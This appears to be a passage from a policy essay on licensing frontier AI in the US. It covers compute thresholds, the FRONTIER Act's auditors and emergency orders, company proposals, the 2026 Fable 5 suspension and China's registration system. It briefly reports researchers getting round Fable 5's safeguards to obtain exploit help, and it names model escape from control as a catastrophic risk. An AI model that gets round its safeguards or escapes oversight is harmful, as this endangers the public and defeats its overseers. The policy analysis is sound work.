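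Regulators in other fields combine several of these approaches. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor has traditionally needed a permit to build it and then a license to operate it, which lasts up to forty years before renewal. A drug company must file its plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug in people, and may begin after thirty days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, it needs the FDA's approval for a particular use, which requires evidence from well-controlled trials that the drug works. An AI law could similarly let developers begin training unless the regulator objects, but require its approval before release.

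The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a model can't help a novice make a pathogen, but outside biologists think the tests were too easy. If the developer needs a license, it has to resolve that doubt before releasing the model. If officials have to prove the danger, the developer can release the model while the doubt remains.

A licensing law also has to specify how a license ends. If licenses expire, as they do in broadcasting, developers must submit new evidence to renew them. Revocation normally follows a hearing, which is too slow when a model has begun attacking other computers. The regulator would therefore also need the power to suspend a license before holding a hearing.

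### Coverage thresholds

Most proposals define which models they cover by computing power, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. A common approximation is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a 500-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would narrowly exclude this one. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations and would cover the model if its developer were also large enough.

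Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, which closes one loophole. But it does not mention the computing used to have a large model write training material for a smaller one, so the smaller model could inherit dangerous skills and stay below the threshold.

Algorithms also improve, so developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. The bill requires officials to consider this when they review the threshold, but allows them only to raise the threshold, not lower it. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could design a pathogen, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

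Financial thresholds are meant to spare small companies. The FRONTIER Act defines a "large" developer as one that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company has to meet both conditions under the Act, whereas Anthropic's proposal would cover a company with either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

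That difference matters for laboratories that raise a lot of money and sell nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, supports the spending test and predicts that the new registry will reveal more about Safe Superintelligence, a secretive company worth $32 billion. But a laboratory without revenue would not be a large developer under the bill's text, however much it spent. It would still have to publish a report on any model it released, and officials could order it to stop.

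### The proposals of 2023 and Altman's reversal

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. He also called for safety standards and independent audits. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues (2023), who included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave fuller reasons for the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe, and that models spread quickly once someone steals or publishes them. They recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards. Licensing was the strictest form of enforcement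 they considered. They thought it justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and warned that it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

Models have since become much more capable. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Attackers could use such a model to find flaws to exploit, so it is hard to argue that models are still too weak to justify a license.

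In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The body could audit license holders, and its staff would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

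None of these proposals became federal law. A Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, but it failed too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, finds that the strictest state bills also failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

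Altman, who had been the industry's best-known supporter of licensing, also changed his position. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

### Proposals before Congress

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. A year later, they were still asking for a vote and wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

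Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are the main sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office announced on July 23 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On November 19, Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow.

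Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz are negotiating a separate bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

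OpenAI and Anthropic have written their own proposals, which the table compares with the three bills. The FRONTIER Act entry uses the July text, and the Anthropic entry combines the June proposal with a draft bill that Politico published in October.

| Proposal | What triggers coverage | Who evaluates | Power to refuse | Public participation | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Department of Energy | Only if the developer does not take part in testing | None specified | None specified |
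| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Private auditors with a federal license | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Comments on rules; anyone can report an incident | Developer gets a hearing, then federal court |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Most advanced models | In dispute | Government can block some releases | Not settled | Company can go to federal court |
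| OpenAI's June blueprint | Most capable models | CAISI | None | Developer publishes the findings | Nothing to appeal |
| Anthropic's proposals | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus revenue or spending | Private evaluators who register with the government | Government can block a model if it shows a court an imminent risk | Developer publishes summaries of its tests | The court decides first |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is closer to a licensing requirement than its title suggests. It would prohibit a company from deploying an advanced AI system unless the company took part in a federal testing program and handed over whatever the program requested, including model weights. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. A developer whose model did badly in the tests could still deploy it, because the bill requires only participation. The Department of Energy would use what it learned from the program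 to advise Congress on permanent oversight.

Other ideas were less developed or had stalled. Senator Mark Warner proposed giving the government access to models before release, but not necessarily the power to block a release. A bill to create an AI Safety Board stalled in September, and the SAFE AI Act was still an outline. The federal charters in Representative Jayapal's plan could work as company licenses, depending on the conditions she attaches.

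Bills that have not passed will expire when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto it. In September he dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as a hoax, and Solender reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, warned against smothering innovation. A new version of the FRONTIER Act, which already has sponsors from both parties, seems more likely to advance than a full licensing law.

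### The FRONTIER Act licenses auditors

The FRONTIER Act would license the auditors of AI developers, not the developers themselves. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private "independent verification organizations". To qualify, an organization would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for judging developers. Each very large developer would hire a licensed organization.

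The auditor would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would examine internal use as well as releases. It would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the auditor would then have seven days to judge whether the response is enough. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

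The auditor has to decide whether a company's policy is good enough, and a separate annual audit would check whether the company follows it. The bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for failures such as denying access or not reporting, but it sets no fine for rejecting the auditor's advice. The Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances, so the strength of the system would depend partly on how officials write those rules.

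The auditor could lose its license if models it had verified were inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the auditor only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct.

The standard for these audits is also more permissive than it sounds. It is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model would pass. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially if they would share in the harm and get little of the benefit. A private organization hired by the developer would make the first judgment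 about whether a model meets the standard.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill's improvements over an earlier draft but objected that a private audit market would take years to develop. The government could do the audits itself. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review of OpenAI's blueprint, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and that government assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private audit industry. But the government would still need to hire people who understand the models, and the companies can pay them far more.

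The delay matters more because the bill would override state laws. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the override is aimed at closely related safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois. It would apply immediately because the provision has no starting date. Officials would have 180 days to write the auditing rules, and existing developers would have a year to hire an auditor once the first auditor with spare capacity was licensed. Even if officials met every deadline, about eighteen months could pass before any developer had to hire an auditor. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the override in an earlier draft would have expired after three years, but the July bill has no such limit.

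### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act does contain a real power to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

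- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to hold it and issue a decision within 30 days.

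A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. A developer could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

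An order could also cover modified versions of the model and later models that learned largely from its outputs. This would partly close the loophole for small models that learn from large ones, but only after officials had identified the danger.

These are strong powers, and they cover training and internal use, which price regulation and access rules would barely affect. But under this bill the government would have to renew its restriction every three months, the reverse of a licensing regime, in which the developer has to renew its permission. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

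The word "imminent" limits the power further. If a developer proposed to train a much more capable model with weak security, the danger might be serious but a year away, and the Secretary would probably have to wait. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill would give the public little role. People could comment on the general rules and report safety incidents in confidence, but the Under Secretary would be required to review only developers' reports. Outsiders would have no right to demand an order, and only the developer could request a hearing.

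### What the companies propose

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release, and a developer could release the model if the evaluation ran late. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response.

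The blueprint would make testing compulsory without requiring approval before release. Testing would still be useful, because a company that released a model against CAISI's public advice would have to defend the decision to customers, courts and Congress. However, leaving each release to the developer fits poorly with the blueprint's principle that decisions about the pace of AI should not belong to any one company.

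Anthropic went further in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory testing and a legal power for the government to block dangerous deployments, and noted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic also wanted fines tied to a company's global revenue, and it opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal.

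Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, was more cautious. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the draft would only require evaluators to register, while the FRONTIER Act would require auditors to have a license. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

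The main difference is that under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's order takes effect before the developer contests it, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a court before it could block the model. If the danger is imminent, the court process could take too long for the power to be useful.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might even make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft. A court requirement would protect developers from the kind of political pressure that the FCC put on ABC. A law could provide that protection and still let officials suspend a model for a few days while a judge considers the evidence.

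### The case for licensing

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell set out when a government should regulate a risky activity in advance instead of letting victims sue afterwards. The case for regulation is stronger if the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or if the company might escape a lawsuit. It is weaker if companies know much more about the risk than officials do, or if regulation is expensive to run.

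Two of Shavell's conditions clearly favor regulating frontier AI in advance. No developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and investigators might never learn which model had helped the person who started it. Administrative costs are also manageable, since a regulator would deal with a handful of companies, whereas the FCC had more than 8,000 stations to renew. Developers understand their models much better than officials do, which weighs against regulating in advance. But it is also a reason to put the burden of proof on developers, because otherwise the government has to gather evidence from the company it is trying to stop.

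Shavell's comparison does not by itself favor a license over the power to order a stop. The argument for a license depends on the harm being irreversible. Officials can't recall published weights if they find a problem, and a model that escapes during internal use may have copied itself before anyone notices. The power to order a stop works only if someone discovers the danger in time and persuades an official to act, whereas a license makes the developer look for the danger first.

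Licensing would also require regular public decisions about whether a developer should train and release its models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could do both for ten years without the Secretary ever making that decision. A licensing body would have to make it each time, and a legislature could require the body to hear from the public and publish its reasons.

The strength of the case for licensing depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If it is very unlikely, requiring licenses would delay every useful model to prevent a harm that probably would not happen. Licensing therefore makes most sense for the few models with the most dangerous abilities.

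### The lack of an agreed safety standard

A regulator needs a standard to license developers against, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a frontier model is safe. Khan finds no accepted methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Even for cyber and biological weapons, evaluators have not settled on common tests. OpenAI's blueprint leaves CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it would evaluate, and never defines "severe risk".

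Definitions can also take years to settle. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later officials had still not decided what companies must report. Khan also warns that Congress could override state laws long before the federal evaluations are ready.

The objection applies to licensed auditors too. Under the FRONTIER Act, each auditor would propose its own tests when applying for a license, subject to the Under Secretary's approval and some minimum requirements. Two auditors could therefore test the same model with different methods and reach different conclusions.

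Since 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. A 2024 technical document asked developers to show that a model refused at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political. This standard is clear because refusals are easy to measure, but it has little to do with whether a model could escape its developer's control.

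A less precise approach is the safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind OpenAI has proposed for training runs. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore operators submit a safety case for each installation. The regulator judges the operator's argument, so it doesn't need one test that fits every kind of platform.

Safety cases can fail if nobody challenges the argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was already safe. A licensing body for AI would need experts who could find the flaws in a developer's argument, and outsiders with enough information to help them.

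The United States also licensed nuclear reactors before it had detailed safety standards. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let a company start building an advanced reactor near Detroit, although the commission's advisers doubted that anyone knew enough to guarantee its safety. Labor unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961 because the company would still need a license to operate the reactor. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, warning that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The reactor later received its license, and part of its core melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

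Douglas's warning suggests that an AI license should begin before training. If a regulator first sees a model when it is ready for release, refusing a license would mean telling the company that it had wasted billions of dollars. At the start of a training run, the regulator could set conditions it already knows how to check, such as protection against theft, limits on the model's internet access and a reliable way to shut it down. It could add requirements on biological and cyber weapons as tests improve.

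Loss of control would remain the hardest risk to address through licensing. Supporters can argue that a developer should not release a model if nobody can tell whether it will stay under control. Opponents can reply that no developer could meet this rule, so it would amount to a ban. Better tests would narrow this disagreement, but until they exist Congress has to decide whether to restrict developers or expose the public to the risk.

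## When government approval counts as public approval

If Congress created a licensing agency for frontier AI, officials whom nobody elected would decide whether a developer could train or release a model. The usual argument for treating their decision as the public's has four steps:

1. Voters elect a legislature.
2. The legislature passes a law that sets a standard.
3. An agency applies the standard to a particular developer.
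4. The agency's approval therefore carries a public mandate.

In 1975 the legal scholar Richard Stewart called this the "transmission belt" theory, because the agency is supposed to carry the legislature's instructions to individual cases. The argument is weaker when an official makes an important choice that the law leaves open.

The first step is true of the United States, within limits. American voters can give a mandate only on behalf of Americans, but a model that helped someone start a pandemic would also endanger people in Lagos and Jakarta, and no national law can fix that. The second and third steps are harder to defend.

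### Vague standards

American courts rarely object when Congress gives an agency a vague standard. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for giving the executive too much legislative power in only two cases, both in 1935. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress told the FCC to collect "sufficient" money from carriers but set no rate or cap, and opponents called this an unlimited power to tax. The Court upheld the law 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that "sufficient" limits the FCC to what the programs need, and that Congress had described which services qualify.

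The challengers also objected that a private company calculates how much the fund needs. Kagan answered that the company only advises and the FCC decides. Congress could therefore rely on private auditors for AI, as the FRONTIER Act would, if a public official kept the final decision.

A court would probably uphold a law that told an agency to license AI models in "the public interest", but a valid law can still leave voters with little idea of what they have authorized. One test is whether someone who read the law could predict which models the agency would refuse. Nobody could predict that from "the public interest". If the law barred models that give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, a reader could predict a good deal, although the agency would still decide how much help is substantial.

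### Who interprets the law

Courts used to defer to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous statutes, which helped the FCC defend its net neutrality orders. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts have special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities and agencies do not.

Suppose a law requires a license for every "new" model, and a developer retrains an old model for a month. Before 2024 the agency could have decided, within reason, whether the result was new, but now a court would decide. The court might follow Congress's words more closely, but voters cannot remove federal judges, and the court might not rule until after the model has gone out of use.

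Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still avoid this problem by expressly authorizing the agency to define a term. A court will then check only that the agency stayed within the authority it was given. If the law said "new, as defined by the commission", the commission could adjust the definition as the technology changed, but the legislature would have decided less.

### Who can fire the regulators

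For most of the twentieth century, Congress protected many regulators from political pressure by allowing the president to fire them only for a cause such as neglect of duty. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without such a cause, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection was unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

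The same day, the Court made an exception for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". An AI commission would have no such tradition. It would write rules, decide cases and sue companies, all of which the Court counts as executive power, so the president could almost certainly fire its members at will.

The ruling partly addresses the complaint that nobody elected the regulators, because a commissioner who answers to the president answers indirectly to the voters. This reasoning works better for general policy than for individual licenses. A president can tell a commission to take biological risks more seriously and defend that choice at the next election. But if the president can fire a commissioner for refusing a license to a political ally, the decision may depend on the ally's connections, and the third step of the delegation argument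 fails.

Congress can still control how a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. Most commissions have only a bare majority from the president's party, so a supermajority would need at least one vote from outside that party. A supermajority requirement would make it harder to grant a license as a favor, but it would also let a minority block one out of spite.

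### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government approved the release of AI models, though no law required it to. President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. A classified test of cyber abilities would determine which models the framework covered. Under the order, nothing in the section on the framework authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

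A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

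The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including competitors', could do the same. This is the company's own account, and the government published no technical findings to compare with it.

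On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organizations. The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in a limited preview instead of the open launch it had planned. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only customers approved by the administration could use GPT-5.6. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that it was limiting the release at the government's request and had told the government who the participants were. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

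The department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch.

The administration presented these events as cooperation on national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department cited a review of "diversion risks", the risk that a controlled product reaches people who should not have it. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security problems proactively (DW).

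There is a reasonable case for the administration's ban, which lasted less than three weeks. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and a president who believed that one of them could help attackers break into power grids could not wait for Congress to act.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them. The center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects that nothing would stop a less legitimate one. For example, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. The center offers no evidence that anything like this has happened.

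"De facto licensing" fairly describes how OpenAI behaved that June. No law made it illegal to launch GPT-5.6 without permission, but OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's product off the market. The term fits the rest of the industry less well. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the government's review will not cover open models.

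The administration did have a statute, but Congress wrote it to control exports, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects to its use for another purpose. Using export law also limited people's rights, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from notice and comment and from ordinary court review. Customers who lost access had no hearing, and the public could not ask a court whether the evidence supported imposing or ending the ban.

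Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. That may be right, but a court can act only if someone sues. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and OpenAI complied with a request. A company with a model to sell will usually prefer a few weeks' delay to a long lawsuit against the government that will review its next model.

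### Registration in China

China has a more formal system. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued rules in 2023 that require some AI services to register. The requirement applies to public services in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which include most general chatbots. A company can develop and use a model internally without registering.

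The company first tests its own model, then applies to the cyberspace office in its province. It submits a safety assessment, details of its training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used for testing. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the model before passing the application to the national regulator. Under the technical standard, a model may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, some of them about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

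Successful applicants receive a number, which they must display. By the end of 2025 the regulator had registered more than 700 services, up from 302 a year earlier. Companies that build an application on a registered model go through a simpler local procedure, and more than 400 had done so.

Chinese officials call this a filing rather than a license, but a company that needs a number cannot lawfully launch without one. The regulator publishes the names of successful applicants without explaining its decisions. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first review for unclear reasons and had to ask its peers what to change.

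| Test for a public mandate | United States, June–July 2026 | Chinese registration |
|---|---|---|
| Elected legislature required approval | No, Congress passed only an export law | No, agencies wrote the rules and China has no competitive national elections |
| Public standard | No, the threshold was classified | Partly, the technical standard is public but some political terms are vague |
| Hearing for affected people | None | Comments on the draft rules, none on individual services |
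| Published reasons | Brief statements only | None |
| Court review | Very limited | Possible on paper, in courts under Communist Party control |
| Power to refuse and revoke | Yes | Yes |

Both governments could clearly stop a model, so that power alone is little evidence of a public mandate. China did better than the United States on written procedure. A Chinese developer could look up what to submit, and the regulator loosened its draft rules after a month of public comment. An American developer could not look up the threshold. But Americans could criticize the decision openly and vote against the people responsible, which gave them a chance to change the system. Chinese users have no comparable way to remove the officials who run theirs.

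### Who takes part in agency decisions

Not everyone is likely to participate just because a statute allows it. In a 2006 study of almost 1,700 comments on more than thirty federal rules, Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee found that businesses had sent more than half. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, but did not do the same for other commenters.

Companies have an even larger advantage before the comment period starts. In 2011, Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters published a study of 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Before proposing a rule, the Environmental Protection Agency had on average about 84 recorded contacts with industry and fewer than one with public interest groups. The White House followed a similar pattern with its AI framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that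 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft that the public had not seen.

Large numbers of comments can mislead too. In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on net neutrality, and New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them. Language models now make it easy to write millions of comments that all look different.

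### Ways to bring the public in

The WLBT case showed what the right to intervene can achieve when someone pays for it. Congress could open an AI licensing agency's hearings to anyone, but people who sue in federal court must show a concrete injury of their own. If a model slightly raises everyone's risk of dying in a pandemic, a court may decide that nobody's injury is distinct from everyone else's. A legal right to particular documents would help, because a court can treat being denied them as an injury.

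Funded consumer advocates solve the problem of what it costs to take part in utility cases. The economist Stephen Littlechild found that settlements negotiated by Florida's consumer advocate accounted for about three quarters of the rate reductions customers received over roughly 25 years. California pays intervenors who make a "substantial contribution" to a utility case. The federal record is worse, since Congress authorized an office of public participation for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in 1978 but the commission didn't open it until 2021.

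An advocate representing the public on AI would have a less obvious goal than one representing utility customers, who nearly all want lower bills. The public is divided over AI. A patient may want a model released quickly because it could speed up medical research, while someone else may want it delayed because of the danger. Congress could fund two advocates, or tell a single advocate to represent the people who would bear the risk, since developers already have good reason to argue for release.

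Public hearings are easier to take part in but attract an unrepresentative group. Katherine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer read the minutes of housing hearings in 97 cities and towns around Boston. The speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male and homeowners, and only about 15% spoke in favor of new housing. Hearings, like written comments, are therefore a weak measure of what the public wants.

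Randomly selected panels do better on this point because the participants do not choose themselves. In 2017 South Korea's government asked such a panel whether to finish two nuclear reactors that were almost 30% built. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on stopping them. After about three months, 471 citizens voted 59.5% to 40.5% to finish the reactors, and Moon accepted the result. In the first survey of the wider public, over a third of respondents had been undecided.

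The Korean panel is a closer precedent for AI licensing than Frazier's proposed council, because it decided whether a dangerous project should go ahead. A panel could not review every model in a few months, but every two years it could recommend how much risk the licensing standard should allow. Experts would then estimate whether a particular model exceeded that level. However, voters cannot remove the panel's members, and whoever writes the question and briefing materials can influence the answer. The legislature would still need to adopt the recommendation to give it legal force.

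The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override the executive's decisions on models. The Supreme Court made that difficult in 1983, when it ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law. The president can veto the law, so overriding a decision that the president supports would normally take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

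An expiry date avoids this problem because Congress does not have to act to end the power. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would end its regulatory system after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is a long time in AI, and a shorter term would give voters more influence. But if Congress could not agree on a renewal, the safety rules would expire along with the power to abuse them.

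### Secret evidence

Secrecy is the hardest problem for a public mandate over AI. Intervenors can't challenge evidence they aren't allowed to see. The delegation argument depends on voters being able to learn what an agency did and elect people who would change it, which they can't do if officials' decisions are secret.

An agency has to keep evidence secret if it could help someone build a weapon. It also has to keep some of its test questions secret, because a developer who saw them could train a model to pass the test.

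The June order classified the threshold for coverage but not the framework, which sets rules on matters such as confidentiality and early access. Officials finished the framework in August but kept it private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. A White House official told Axios that the details being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for publication. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

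Officials also reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviews while the government implemented the order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Outsiders had few other ways to compare a developer's claims with a government evaluation.

The Fable case suggests how much an agency could safely publish. The government's June 12 letter gave Anthropic no details. By June 30, Anthropic had told the public what kind of weakness the researchers had found, what the model had done and how the company had responded, without publishing the prompts or the code. A regulator could have given reasons at the same level of detail when it issued the order.

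A licensing law could require that level of detail every time. The agency would publish the standard, the kinds of tests it ran, the conditions it imposed and any disagreement among its evaluators, but withhold the prompts, laboratory methods and unpatched software flaws. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, similarly wants evaluations to be "as transparent as practicable" while drawing on classified information. The law would need to specify who decides what is practicable, because an agency that has made a mistake has a reason to claim that the evidence is too dangerous to publish.

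Judges can check this because they can read secret evidence in private. ARI's blueprint would let senior officials stop a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm to grant the extension. Judges sometimes decline to review secret matters, however. In 1981 the Supreme Court considered whether the Navy had to publish an environmental study of a site in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons. The Navy would not confirm whether it planned to keep any there. The Court held that the Navy did not have to publish the study, and that whether it had complied with the law was "beyond judicial scrutiny". An AI statute should state that courts may examine classified evidence and must rule on it.

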